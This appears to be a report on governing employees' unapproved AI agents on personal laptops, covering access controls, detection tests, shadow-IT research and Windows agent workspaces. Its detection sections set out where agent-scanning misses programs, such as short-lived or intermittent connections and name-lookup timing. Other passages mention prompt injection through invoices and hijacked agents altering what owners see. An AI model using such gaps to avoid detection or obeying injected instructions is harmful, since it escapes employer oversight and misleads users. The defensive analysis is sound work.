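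The rule has two gaps in the clerk's case. It applies only to services that use the firm's sign-in system, and many small firms use an invoicing service with its own username and password. In such a firm, the rule would protect mail but not payments. The rule also checks the device at sign-in, whereas a cloud agent with an OAuth grant presents a token from its maker's servers, perhaps weeks later. The mail provider's own rules determine how it treats a token it has already issued. A firm that relies on conditional access therefore also needs to restrict which outside apps its staff can approve, and to review the grants they made before the rule existed.

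### Managed browsers, remote desktops and download limits

A managed browser is a browser, or one profile in it, that the employer configures. The clerk would have to do all work there and would keep the personal browser or profile unchanged. According to Microsoft, the work and personal windows in Edge don't share passwords or other data. An agent that runs as an extension in the clerk's own Chrome profile therefore doesn't inherit the work sign-ins, but it would if the clerk opened work mail in that profile.

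The employer can also restrict what leaves the work window. Microsoft describes data-loss rules inside Edge that detect and stop risky uploads, downloads, copying and printing. It says that if the employer restricts pasting to its own apps, screen-capture protection turns on automatically in every tab of the work profile. An agent on the laptop that relies on screenshots would then normally get nothing useful from those tabs.

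A remote desktop goes further by keeping the work off the laptop. The mail, the browser and the invoices are on a Windows computer in a data centre, and the clerk's laptop receives a picture of that computer's screen and sends back clicks and typing. The clerk installs a viewer, and the firm controls nothing else on the laptop. An agent that searches the laptop's disk or browser cookies finds no work data.

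The remote desktop can still be captured as it appears on screen. Microsoft's *Enable screen capture protection in Azure Virtual Desktop & Windows 365* describes a setting that blacks out remote content in screenshots and screen sharing, and recommends also turning off clipboard and drive sharing. With this setting on, the clerk can't connect through an ordinary web page and has to use a supported app. A phone can connect only if an app management policy on it also blocks screen capture.

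Limits on downloads are the narrowest tool. The clerk installs nothing for them and may notice them only when a file won't save. Microsoft (2024) added rules to Edge that block or record downloads during a work session, including on unmanaged devices. Microsoft's *New advanced data protection for BYOD and AI in Edge for Business* (2025) announced a preview of more selective limits. For example, a worker on a personal device could download a benefits brochure but not records containing social security numbers.

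The finer version required Microsoft 365 E5, a plan for large organisations, so the clerk's firm may not have it. Either version would keep supplier invoices out of the laptop's downloads folder, where OpenClaw could otherwise read them at any time, even months later, but would not change what an agent can read from the page while it is open.

### What the owner's software can still read

All these tools are limited because the clerk has to see a work page on the laptop's screen to use it, and software that the laptop's owner has allowed to read the screen or files may then read it too. The employer's browser or viewer is just one program on a computer whose owner controls the operating system's permissions. Operating systems offer this kind of access deliberately, for example so that programs can read the screen aloud to people who cannot see it.

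Microsoft acknowledges that its screen capture protection works through standard operating system functions and isn't a substitute for digital rights management, a stricter kind of copy protection. It may not fully block some macOS programs, so Microsoft recommends Windows machines for highly sensitive content. Microsoft also offers a watermark that an administrator can use to trace the session if someone photographs the screen.

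These controls are still worth having, because most people who use an unapproved agent aren't trying to defeat them. Canale and Soulis consider the typical user to be a well-intentioned employee who may not know that a policy exists. Such an employee asks an agent to "go through this week's invoices" and gives it access to whatever is open. If the work mail is in a protected window, the agent can't read it, and the employee learns that the firm doesn't want the agent there. The same controls would do much less against an employee determined to use the agent anyway.

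Official advice on personal devices largely predates the problem. The main guide from the US standards agency NIST, *Mobile Device Security* (Boeckl, Grayson and colleagues, 2023), came out three years before Dots and Muse and concentrates on mobile devices. NIST presents it as showing that organisations can meet their security and privacy needs with products already on the market. The dangers that ADMIN Magazine's *NIST Guidance for Mobile Device Security* quotes from it include phishing, eavesdropping and lost phones. In those cases someone gains access against the owner's wishes, whereas the clerk gave the agent access willingly.

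### Why behaviour alone does not reveal an agent

A firm that can't keep an agent away from work pages may still want to detect it. One way is to look for programs that behave like agents, such as those that keep a connection open to a remote server and run commands between messages. Canale and Soulis tested this approach in their November 2026 study of Agent Detector and found that it flags too many programs that aren't agents.

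An observer can see two kinds of information about a running program p, its behaviour β(p) and its identity ι(p), written together as x(p) = (β(p), ι(p)). Behaviour includes which programs p starts and how often it connects to the internet. Identity is any name that shows what the software is or which service it contacts.

Suppose an agent calls a language model every few seconds and passes commands to a command line. If it called a public catalogue of software libraries instead of the model, with nothing else changed, it would be an ordinary automation script with exactly the same behaviour. Canale and Soulis call the two programs behavioural twins. A detector that looks only at β must classify both the same way, so it either flags a harmless script or misses the agent.

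They describe this as a trivial statement, and it does not rule out every behavioural method, because real agents and scripts seldom behave identically. For example, text from a language model arrives in a recognisable rhythm, which a more sophisticated detector might pick up. Their tests cover only simple rules based on which programs start others and which hold connections.

Agent Detector combines the two kinds of evidence. It first identifies programs linked to a language model, usually by comparing their connections with a catalogue of 184 entries, and then checks only those programs for a command line.

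### The test bench

Canale and Soulis ran their tests on one Windows 11 laptop, the first author's development machine. They wrote 12 synthetic agents, most of which kept a connection open to a real AI service and called it every five seconds with an invalid key. The service refused each call, so the tests sent no data and cost nothing. Between calls, most of the agents passed a harmless command to a command line.

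The test also included nine harmless workloads and three AI components that are not agents in themselves, such as a program that calls a model but has no tools. Three of the workloads were counterparts of the agents, five were ordinary developer tasks such as downloading and building software, and one was a script that had inherited a setting for connecting to an AI service. The researchers ran everything five times with an ordinary user's rights and used the result that occurred in most runs.

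| Detector | Agents caught (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components flagged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Script runtime with a web connection and a command line | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Any program with a web connection and a command line | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. On the laptop itself, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer. The name-based rule failed for a different reason, since a home-made agent has no product name to match.

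A perfect score on 21 cases is weak evidence of performance in a real company. The 95% confidence interval for the share of agents caught is 74% to 100%, which overlaps with the intervals for both behavioural rules. Two of the twelve detections also held in only three of five runs.

Canale and Soulis also used the tests to improve the detector. An early version raised a false alarm on the inherited setting, and a later one missed all four agents whose AI providers use shared addresses. They corrected both faults and reran the tests, so, as they acknowledge, those results show that the corrections work but not how the detector would perform on new cases. In three further tests of known weak points, it missed all three agents, including one that ran for only five seconds and finished before the scan.

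The timing also favoured the detector, which scanned each agent within seconds of its start but in a company would scan once an hour. Many AI providers share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector identifies them from a short-lived record that Windows keeps of the names it has recently looked up. This record lasts at most a minute for OpenAI and up to five minutes for the other three providers tested. An agent that opens one connection and keeps it open for an hour never looks up the name again, so an hourly scan will usually miss it. Anthropic, however, reserves a range of addresses for its service, so a connection to that range reveals the program at any time.

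### An agent that comes and goes

Most of the synthetic agents were easy to detect because they stayed connected throughout. To test a more realistic pattern, Canale and Soulis wrote an agent that called Anthropic's service every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. They scanned it 40 times at random moments over about seven minutes. The agent was connected during 18 of the scans, and the detector reported it in 15 of the 40 (38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 54%).

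Scans repeat, so a later scan may catch an agent that an earlier one missed. If each scan independently had a one-in-three chance of catching the agent, at least one of four scans would catch it with probability 1 − (2/3)^4, or about 80%. This figure is rough because the measured one-in-three rate is uncertain. Using the ends of its confidence interval gives a range of 65% to 96%.

There is good reason to doubt that the scans are independent. The main tests included the same agent, with three scans per run at nearly the same moments each time. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance of catching the agent, each run would catch it about 70% of the time, and the chance of five misses in a row would be roughly 1 in 440. Yet when Canale and Soulis repeated the tests with administrator rights, the detector missed the agent in all five runs, because the agent's calls and the scans both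 came at regular intervals and kept missing each other in the same way. In the other set of runs, where the scans started slightly earlier, the detector caught the agent three times out of five.

The clerk's working habits would create a similar problem over a day, because the 38% applies while the agent is working. If the firm did manage the laptop and scanned it every hour, and the agent spent twenty minutes on invoices, most likely no scan would fall in those twenty minutes. The scans before and after could not detect a live connection, so four scans in a day could include only one with any chance of doing so, or none. The detector can still recognise commercial products from traces on the disk after they stop running, but not a short script.

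### Does shadow IT compound?

Canale and Soulis think detection is urgent because agents can create more shadow IT by themselves. They base this on a simple model of what could happen, not on measurements from any company.

In the version without agents, S(t) is the number of unapproved tools in a company in month t, and A(t) is the number of employees who adopt such tools. Each adopter adds κ tools a month, and the company retires a share δ of the existing ones, either because it finds them or because people stop using them:

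S(t+1) = (1 − δ) S(t) + κ A(t)

Once all N employees are adopters, the total settles at κN/δ. Agents change two things. People can make new tools such as scripts and automations much faster, at a rate ρ. And a fraction φ of those tools are themselves agents, which create others at a rate σ without anyone asking. If X(t) is the number of such tools,

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(t) + ρ A(t)

If σφ is smaller than δ, the total still levels off, but at a higher level. If σφ is larger, the total grows exponentially because the tools reproduce faster than the company retires them.

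Canale and Soulis illustrate this with invented values in which each agent user makes one new tool every two months and the company retires 5% of the tools each month. Their figures imply σφ is 10%, so the total grows by about 5% a month and doubles in a little over a year. If the company retires 15% a month instead, the total levels off at ten tools per employee, still ten times the level without agents.

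The model's weak point is σ, which is how often a tool made by an agent goes on to make another without human involvement. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of it, and they don't claim that any organisation is above the threshold. The growth is also built into the equations, which leave out anything that would slow it in practice, such as employees running out of useful things to automate. The model is more persuasive about retirement, since a company can't deliberately retire a tool it has never found. On a worker's own computer, the rate at which the employer deliberately retires tools is close to zero whatever the other values are.

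### What the firm can find in its own accounts

Agent Detector cannot help with the family laptop, which the firm doesn't manage. The firm has to look in its own accounts instead, where the agent must leave some trace if it does any work. Whether the law allows an employer to study a worker's records closely is a separate question.

Online services can offer three kinds of record. A sign-in log lists the time, internet address, and type of browser or device for each sign-in. A list of OAuth grants shows which outside apps a user has connected, and with what permissions. An activity record shows what the account did, such as which messages it opened or which payments it entered. How much of this a small firm gets depends on the service and often on the firm's subscription.

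What the records reveal depends mostly on how the agent got in:

| How the agent gets in | Sign-in log | Grants and keys | Activity record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud agent with an OAuth grant | The clerk's own sign-in on the day of the approval | The agent maker's app and its permissions | Requests from that app, if the service records which app made them |
| Cloud agent using its own browser and the clerk's password | A sign-in from an unfamiliar address, perhaps in a data centre | Nothing | Actions in the clerk's name |
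| Program with an API key | Often nothing | The key, if administrators can see users' keys | Requests made with the key, if the service records it |
| Agent in the clerk's own browser | The usual laptop and the usual address | Nothing | Actions in the clerk's name |

An OAuth grant gives the firm the best evidence, because it names the app. If "ChatGPT" appears among the apps connected to the clerk's mailbox, the firm knows which company has access and can revoke the grant without touching the laptop. A sign-in from a data centre is weaker evidence, because it could equally come from a cloud agent, a thief with the clerk's password, or the clerk using a VPN, which routes traffic through another location. Someone has to ask the clerk to find out which.

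When the agent works in the clerk's own browser, the employer has only the activity record to go by, and that record can look the same whether the agent or the clerk did the work. It might show 30 invoices entered in four minutes under the clerk's identity. An agent could have done that, but so could a clerk who had prepared a spreadsheet and used the service's import function. An employer that treated speed as proof would sometimes wrongly accuse a clerk of using an agent.

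These records also show a grant only after the clerk has made it, so the agent may have read a year of supplier correspondence by the time the firm notices the new app. Revoking access doesn't retrieve what the agent's maker has already stored. If the firm never checks the list of grants, the app can go unnoticed for as long as the clerk keeps paying for the subscription.

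## What do BYOD and shadow IT studies show about bans and alternatives?

An employer that cannot see an AI agent on an employee's laptop can still ban it or offer a better alternative. Companies faced the same choice over file-sharing sites, homemade databases and personal phones long before AI agents existed. Research from that period explains well why people bypass the IT department, but provides much less evidence about what bans or approved alternatives achieve.

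### Why staff go around the IT department

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) is the widest review. They searched six databases for research published between January 2000 and August 2018, followed up the references, and kept 107 papers. Some concern shadow IT and others what they call business-managed IT, meaning systems that a department runs for itself with the IT department's knowledge. They counted how many papers mention each cause of shadow IT and business-managed IT.

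| Cause | Share of papers mentioning it |
|---|---|
| Official systems fall short | 41% |
| The IT department and the rest of the business misunderstand each other | 41% |
| Employees want to perform well, or copy colleagues | 30% |
| The IT department is slow | 21% |
| Tools have become easy to get | 21% |
| Staff expect to save money | 19% |
| Staff know enough to manage alone | 17% |
| Rules are missing or weak | 12% |
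| Staff don't know the rules | 8% |

The table's percentages are shares of papers, not of employees, so a cause scores highly if researchers often write about it. Of the 107 papers, 63 are qualitative, mostly interviews and case studies, and 22 contain no data of their own. The table is a reasonable list of motives but a poor guide to their relative strength. For example, ignorance of the rules may be much more common among employees than its 8% share of papers suggests. Klotz and colleagues cite Dittes and colleagues, who found that 80% of the employees who violated IT standards did not know they were doing so.

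Most of these motives fit the accounts clerk, who is behind on work and has a tool at home that will do the job. They also fit what Australian infrastructure managers told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues about chatbots. One described databases from the 1980s, and others complained of four- and five-year planning cycles. Some employees took their executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment. Suppliers added to the confusion by switching on AI features inside software the organisation had already approved.

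Shadow IT also has benefits that an effective ban would remove. In the review, 33% of papers mention productivity gains and the same share mention security or privacy risks. People's jobs affect which of these they notice. Klotz and colleagues cite interviews by Khalil and colleagues in which all ten IT managers raised security threats, but only four of the ten business managers were concerned about them.

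### Do IT chiefs vastly underestimate it?

Klotz and colleagues write in their review's introduction that chief information officers (CIOs) vastly underestimate shadow IT, citing a 2015 article on the trade site CIO.com. Canale and Soulis quote this line as the review's conclusion, but Klotz and colleagues did not derive it from their 107 papers.

*CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT* (TechCentral.ie, 2015) attributes the claim in its title to a study by Cisco, the network equipment company. According to Cisco's *Shadow IT and the CIO dilemma*, the data came from the networks of large customers in the United States, Europe, Canada and Australia between January 2013 and July 2015. On average, CIOs estimated that 51 cloud services were running in their organisation, but Cisco counted about 730, or 14 times as many (CIO Dive). By January 2016, Cisco (2016) had raised the ratio to "up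 to 25 times" in a press release for a product that finds such services.

Cisco was selling a remedy for the problem it measured, but it counted real traffic, and its commercial interest probably doesn't explain a gap that large. The number is less useful for judging risk, because a service that one person opened once counts the same as one that holds the customer list. Cisco also studied large companies, and the owner of a small wholesale firm may have a better idea of what a dozen colleagues use in the office, though not of what they use at home, which Cisco's network data could not show either.

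### What became of 27 shadow systems

Organisations sometimes keep shadow IT after discovering it. In *Leaving the Shadow*, Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020) traced 27 shadow systems through 35 interviews with 29 people, mostly in 2015 and 2016. The systems belonged to 17 organisations with headquarters in Germany or Switzerland, most of them medium-sized or large. After the IT department found out about the systems, the organisations replaced 11 and shut down four without a replacement. Of the 12 that survived, the IT department took over four, and the departments that had built or bought them kept the other eight.

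Whether a system survived depended largely on its quality. Nearly all the discontinued systems had both technical faults and problems involving people, such as reliance on the one employee who understood the system. A recycling firm's subsidiary, for example, had bought an onboard computer to route its trucks. It ran on an ageing version of Windows, the software supplier went bankrupt, and headquarters didn't consider the task important enough for an immediate replacement. At a mid-sized bank, by contrast, a project team had built a good system for distributing market data, many people relied on it, and the IT department took it over.

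The relationship between the IT unit and the staff using a system affected how the change went more than whether the system survived. An IT services company replaced a home-made planning database that had nearly caused serious failures. It brought in the employee who had built the database, who contributed their knowledge to the new system. At a reinsurance company, the sales staff had turned to outside consultants because they didn't trust the IT unit, and they still distrusted it after the system was replaced.

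The study by Fürstenau and colleagues shows that a firm has more choices than tolerating a tool or forbidding it. If the wholesale firm discovered the clerk's agent, it could revoke the agent's access, supply an agent of its own, or write down which tasks the clerk may give to the private one. Taking over the clerk's agent would be awkward, because it runs on a personal subscription and is also used for the family's holidays. The 12 survivors don't show that 44% of shadow systems deserve to be kept, because Fürstenau and colleagues asked people for cases they considered critical or revealing, and every case had already come to light.

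### How much trouble people will put up with

Security researchers have also studied why people follow rules at all. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and found that employees weigh the time and effort a rule takes them against what they and the organisation gain from it. The researchers called the amount of trouble people will accept for the organisation's sake a compliance budget. Each demand uses up some of it, and once it runs out, people look for ways around the next rule.

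Seventeen interviews can't show how many minutes a day the budget amounts to, and it presumably differs between people and employers. The idea is still useful because it treats all of a firm's rules as drawing on the same limited goodwill. A firm that requires a protected browser, a second-factor check at every login and a ban on downloads may have little goodwill left when it asks staff not to use their agents for work.

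On this account, enrolling a private device is a lot to ask of workers, who must accept that the employer could reset the machine and list its programs, while most of the benefit goes to the employer. Workers lose little by refusing unless their job depends on it. Klotz and colleagues cite Ortbach and colleagues for the view that the trust behind a BYOD arrangement may be worth more than stricter rules. A firm that wants some control over home machines may therefore get further with a request that leaves most of the laptop alone, such as using one browser profile for work.

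### The case that bans fail

Many people in security think bans make matters worse, and Goyal (2026) makes this claim in the title of an opinion piece, *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure*. Canale and Soulis similarly argue that blocking pushes people towards personal devices and websites, where the organisation loses even the partial view it had. They also cite a model of "bring your own AI" governance in which prohibition leaves about as much risk as a baseline approach.

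A model of this kind calculates what would happen if employees behaved as the modellers assume, so it can't serve as evidence that they do. A simpler version makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. Suppose the risk from unapproved AI is the number of uses, u, multiplied by the expected harm from each use, h. A ban stops a share c of the uses, and the uses that continue become m times as harmful because people hide them. The risk after the ban is

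(1 − c) u × m h

and the ban reduces risk only if (1 − c) m is less than 1. If the ban stops 40% of uses, the hidden ones would have to become about 1.7 times as harmful to cancel the benefit. If it stops 80%, they would have to become five times as harmful. Prohibition leaves risk near its old level if few people obey, or if secrecy makes the remaining uses a lot more dangerous.

The Australian interviews contain evidence for both conditions, though only as managers' impressions. One manager pointed out that staff can always photograph a screen, and several compared banning generative AI to banning pens or phones. The one operator without known shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early, but the interviews don't show whether the block worked or the use moved to phones the operator doesn't see.

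Italy's temporary loss of ChatGPT was closer to an experiment. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there until late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the coding output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. In the first version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Data on internet searches and on traffic through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, showed a clear rise in the use of tools for getting around blocks.

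This is decent evidence that some people evaded the ban within days, but it doesn't show how many. The Tor figures don't capture Italians who went without ChatGPT for the month. The effect on work is also less certain than the first version suggests. Using data on more than 36,000 users, the same researchers later found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

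The Italian block was also stronger than anything an employer can impose on a home laptop, because OpenAI turned Italian visitors away. The clerk could break the firm's rule by carrying on as before, without needing Tor. So c is probably lower for a workplace ban on home use, unless the clerk respects the rule.

However, the concern that a ban drives AI use out of sight matters less at home, where the firm already sees almost nothing of the clerk's agent. A ban could still hide some use, since a clerk who fears no punishment might mention the agent in conversation or ask for help when a payment looks wrong. A ban that covers only office computers is more dangerous, because it gives people a reason to move the work to a machine with weaker protection.

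### The case that alternatives work

Most advice is sceptical of bans and recommends providing an approved tool. One Australian manager told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that staff will find their own tools if the employer supplies none. But only 5% of the 107 papers that Klotz and colleagues reviewed discuss closing the gap between what staff need and what the official systems do. In one of the few direct tests they cite, Haag and colleagues found that people who used a shadow system and people who kept to the official one rated the official system equally useful, and concluded that improving it would probably not stop people from using shadow systems.

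Employers can increase the use of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Where employers encouraged chatbots, 83% of workers had used them, compared with 47% elsewhere. Some of the difference may be because employers with keen staff are more likely to encourage chatbots. These figures also don't show how many of the 83% kept a private account.

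That omission matters because encouraging AI use could raise approved and unapproved use together. In a hypothetical firm of 100 people, 47 use AI, all through private accounts. The firm then buys a licence and encourages everyone to use AI, and the number of users rises to 83. Private-account use falls only if fewer than 47 of those 83 people, about 57%, still use private accounts. In Verizon's data, 67% of the people using AI services on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts, although that figure mixes firms that supply a tool with firms that don't.

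The Australian managers mostly describe staff using approved and private tools side by side. Many of their organisations had introduced Microsoft's Copilot, but staff kept using ChatGPT, particularly where Copilot did less or was harder to get. One manager attributed this to timing, since the policies arrived when "people were already using ChatGPT" and the habit continued. Cost was another obstacle, because approved tools need a budget, unlike the free one. None of these organisations reported counts of private use from before and after its official tool arrived, so the managers' belief that providing one helps is informed opinion.

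Several operators combined the two approaches by supplying a tool first and then restricting the public ones. This order seems the most promising because the restriction then burdens staff less, and the idea of a compliance budget suggests they will be more willing to accept it. The blocking of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, may be an example. Every operator blocked it after government advice, and none of the managers is quoted as saying that the block backfired. Staff could still use ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot.

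### What firms told staff about OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent, was companies' first real test in dealing with software that acts. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* reproduces much of a WIRED report on how they reacted in January and February 2026. Jason Grad, who runs the internet proxy company Massive, warned its 20 employees about OpenClaw on 26 January, before any of them had installed it. A Meta executive, who spoke anonymously, told a team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs.

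At the software company Valere, an employee recommended OpenClaw on an internal channel on 29 January, and the company's president replied that it was strictly banned. A week later, Valere let its research team run the program on an old computer to look for flaws. The team recommended limiting who could give it orders and password-protecting its control panel, and added that users have to "accept that the bot can be tricked". Valere's chief executive gave the team 60 days to make it safe for business use. Another company, Dubrink, bought an isolated machine for testing.

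CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* contains the most detailed of these rules. It forbids staff to connect a personal device running OpenClaw to the company's private network, office Wi-Fi, internal tools or single sign-on, the shared login for its services. It also forbids linking the program to company mail or files, or to a browser signed in to company services. Anyone who has already made any of these connections must disconnect and inform the security team.

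| Company | What the rule forbids | Does it reach a home machine? | How a breach at home could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, one team | OpenClaw on regular work laptops | No | There would be no breach |
| Massive | OpenClaw on company hardware or near work-linked accounts | Yes, once the agent uses a work account | The list of OAuth grants, if the agent used one |
| Valere | Any use, later relaxed for a test machine | Not clearly | Mostly by the employee saying so |
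| CloudOne Digital | Personal devices with OpenClaw on company systems, and company data in OpenClaw | Yes | The employee's own report, or an unfamiliar app in the account |

The Meta executive's rule is the easiest to check, but it doesn't cover the family laptop. CloudOne Digital's rule covers nearly every route the clerk's agent could take, but the company can verify very little of it. The alert provides for technical detection and blocking only "as appropriate". Even a firm that requires a protected browser at sign-in would know only that the browser was present, and could not tell from that whether OpenClaw was running beside it.

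These responses all name a single product, so the clerk could obey every one of them and still connect a Dot to the work mailbox. CloudOne Digital's alert lists four names for OpenClaw and its relatives, which had already changed names twice in a few weeks. A rule about what an agent may do with work accounts would last longer than a list of product names.

Alternatives followed within months. Pearl (2026), in *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, relays a WIRED report that Meta was encouraging employees to use its own OpenClaw-like agent platform. United Nations University's *From laptop to organization deploying OpenClaw at scale without forking it* describes a hosted version with a proper sign-in page, where each user gets a workspace in the browser. Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* reports that Nvidia and several start-ups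 were also working on safer versions for companies. Cisco's *OpenClaw hype risk and my first impression* (2026) is enthusiastic about local agents but warns against unmanaged ones on company laptops. Both Cisco and Nvidia have products to sell in this area.

It is unknown whether staff at these organisations stopped using private agents as a result. Meta's change of course suggests that the February warning was more about an unvetted program than about agents in general. By September, the employees warned against that program had been told which one they could use instead.

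### What a rule does when nobody can check it

A ban can be useful even if some employees evade it, because it tells people what the firm expects. This matters if Dittes and colleagues are right that most violators don't know they are violating anything. Someone who learns that the firm objects may stop out of loyalty or caution. A clerk who has an agent enter invoices, for example, probably isn't attached to doing it that way and may never have thought that it concerned anyone else.

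It also helps to set the rule early. Grad's warning reached Massive's staff before the first installation, whereas the Australian policies on chatbots came after staff were in the habit of using them. The same managers reported no shadow agents in early 2026. If that was even half accurate, many employers still had time to set expectations before their staff developed a routine.

A written rule also lets the firm discipline the clerk after a loss without an argument about whether the conduct was allowed, and show a customer or an insurer what precautions it took. For this, the firm needs proof that the clerk knew the rule. Canale and Soulis designed their detector's notice partly to provide that proof by recording which version of the policy each employee acknowledged. A small firm could get much the same record by emailing the rule and asking for a reply.

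Proof that an employee knew the rule is useful to the firm, but it doesn't recover a payment that went to a thief. If the firm never checks compliance and invokes the rule only after something goes wrong, this can also look like an attempt to blame a junior employee, especially if managers were quietly pleased with how fast the invoices went in. Rules of this kind are better at telling people what they should do than at protecting the firm when something goes wrong.

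Severe penalties can undermine the rule's most practical benefit, which is getting employees to report past use. CloudOne Digital asks anyone who has used OpenClaw, even briefly, to report it so that the company can replace keys and check the device. An employee who expects dismissal has a strong reason to uninstall the program and say nothing. Uninstalling an agent does not necessarily cancel its tokens and keys, so any that an attacker has copied may still work. A firm that wants to hear about past use would do better to promise not to punish employees who report it.

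### From file-sharing to software that acts

Nearly all the older research concerns tools that store, calculate or send things when a person tells them to. Its findings on why people use unapproved tools should apply well to agents, since a slow official process is as good a reason to use an agent as to use a private spreadsheet. Its findings on how companies discover these tools apply poorly. Shadow systems tend to surface when other people come to depend on them, when a company reorganises, or when something breaks and the IT department has to help. The clerk's agent has one user and its maker supports it, so it may never surface in any of these ways.

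The firm may also come to depend on a shadow system without knowing it. In the review, 15% of papers mention the risk that such a system stops working when its creator leaves. With a personal agent, the instructions for handling invoices, the exceptions for difficult suppliers and the history of past decisions could be in the clerk's private account, and the firm would lose them when the clerk resigns.

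An AI agent can also do more harm per use than a file-sharing site. Someone who puts a price list on a file-sharing site creates one unwanted copy, and the site does nothing further with it. An agent with access to the mailbox and the invoicing service can keep acting for months on one permission. An attacker who takes control of it can also deceive its user. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a security researcher, O'Reilly, who found hundreds of OpenClaw servers exposed online and pointed out that whoever controls one can filter or alter the messages its owner sees. In the simple model above, h is therefore larger, so a ban that stops even a modest share of uses prevents more harm than a similar ban on file-sharing would have.

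Providing an approved AI agent takes more care than providing an approved file-sharing service. With file-sharing, an approved service solved much of the problem because the main concern was where the data went and who could open it. A company agent keeps the firm's data under the firm's contract and gives the firm a log, but an invoice with hidden instructions can mislead that agent too. The firm therefore has to decide what its agent may do without asking, such as whether it may change a supplier's bank details. An approved agent that is allowed to do everything could be more dangerous than a private one that only reads mail.

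A company agent also replaces only part of what the clerk's personal agent does. An employee can switch from a private chatbot to a licensed one and lose only some history, because the two do much the same things. But people value a personal agent partly because it handles their whole life, including the dentist's appointment that clashes with a supplier's call. The firm's agent won't have access to the private calendar, and shouldn't. The clerk will presumably keep both, so what matters for the firm is whether its agent handles invoices well enough that the clerk has no reason to give them to the personal one.

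## What can operating-system and agent makers switch on or off?

Microsoft, Apple and the companies that make agents can change the software on the accounts clerk's family laptop, but the clerk's firm cannot. Their updates can add a permission prompt, limit what an agent may open or remove a feature, all without the firm's involvement. How far this restrains an agent depends on whether it runs inside the boundaries these companies have built, and on who turns those boundaries on.

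### A separate account for the agent

In October 2025, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) proposed giving an agent its own account on the computer and a separate place to work, called the agent workspace, instead of running it with all of its user's access. The first agent to use the workspace was Copilot Actions, a feature that lets Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, click and type in other programs. According to *Copilot on Windows* (2025), Microsoft began releasing it on 17 November to Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows.

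Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows setting called "Experimental agentic features", which is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. Windows can then create a separate account for each agent. When the user assigns a task, the agent works in its own Windows session, with its own desktop, while the user carries on in theirs. Because Windows treats the agent much like a second user, early versions sometimes warned at shutdown that someone else was still using the PC.

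The agent's account has limited access to the user's files, but it can request access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the newer preview versions, Windows asks the user before sharing them, and a settings page for each agent offers "allow always", "ask every time" and "never allow". The choice covers all six folders together, so a clerk who lets the agent sort holiday photographs also lets it read Downloads, where browsers usually save invoices. The agent can also use any program installed for all users of the computer.

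Browsers keep their cookies outside those six folders, so an agent in the workspace should start without the clerk's sign-ins. That is an improvement on an agent in the clerk's own Chrome window, but the clerk can undo it by signing in to the work mail inside the workspace. Microsoft also warns of prompt injection, which the workspace doesn't prevent, though it limits what a misled agent can reach.

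### The same switch at work and at home

On a managed PC, the IT department can make the decision instead of the user. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) lists what the department can control through Intune, including the workspace and "agent connectors", small programs that let an agent use an app or a system tool. IT staff can also read logs of what the connectors did.

According to Microsoft's technical reference, *Policy CSP WindowsAI*, employers can use the workspace policy to force the workspace on, force it off, or leave the choice to the user. Employers have less control over Recall, which saves snapshots of the screen. An IT department can block the saving but can't turn it on for a worker, because each user has to opt in.

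The reference lists the workspace policy for the Enterprise and Education editions of Windows but not for Pro. In spring 2026, it listed the policy only for preview versions. Many small firms buy Pro, so the clerk's firm might be unable to set this policy even on laptops it owns and manages.

In May 2026 Microsoft released Agent 365, a service for overseeing agents that costs employers $15 per user a month. Customers in an early-access programme could see which of their Windows devices ran OpenClaw and block common ways of starting it. None of this covers a PC the organisation hasn't enrolled.

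On a home computer, anyone with an administrator account can turn agent workspaces on or off. On the family laptop, that is the clerk. If the clerk's partner is also an administrator, the partner can turn them on for the clerk's account too. The household therefore decides whether an agent can request access to the folder with the firm's invoices, though nobody there is likely to see this as a decision about the firm.

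Leaving the setting off is not clearly safer. Microsoft explains that the setting has no AI abilities of its own and only creates the contained space. With it off, Copilot Actions can't run, but OpenClaw or a home-made script can still run in the clerk's ordinary session with the clerk's full access. An employer that forces the workspace off and does nothing about other agents may remove the safest place for an agent to run.

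| Control | On the family laptop | On a PC the firm manages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent workspace | Any administrator turns it on or off for all users | IT can force it on or off, in some editions of Windows |
| Agent connectors | The user answers prompts and can change the choice later | IT can turn connectors off or set a minimum security level |
| OpenClaw | The owner decides whether to run it | IT can look for it and block common ways of starting it |

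### From the workspace to containers

In mid-2026, Microsoft still described the workspace setting as a preview and was by then putting most of its effort into a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced MXC in June as an early preview. Millward's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026) reports that it was generally available on Windows 11 by October.

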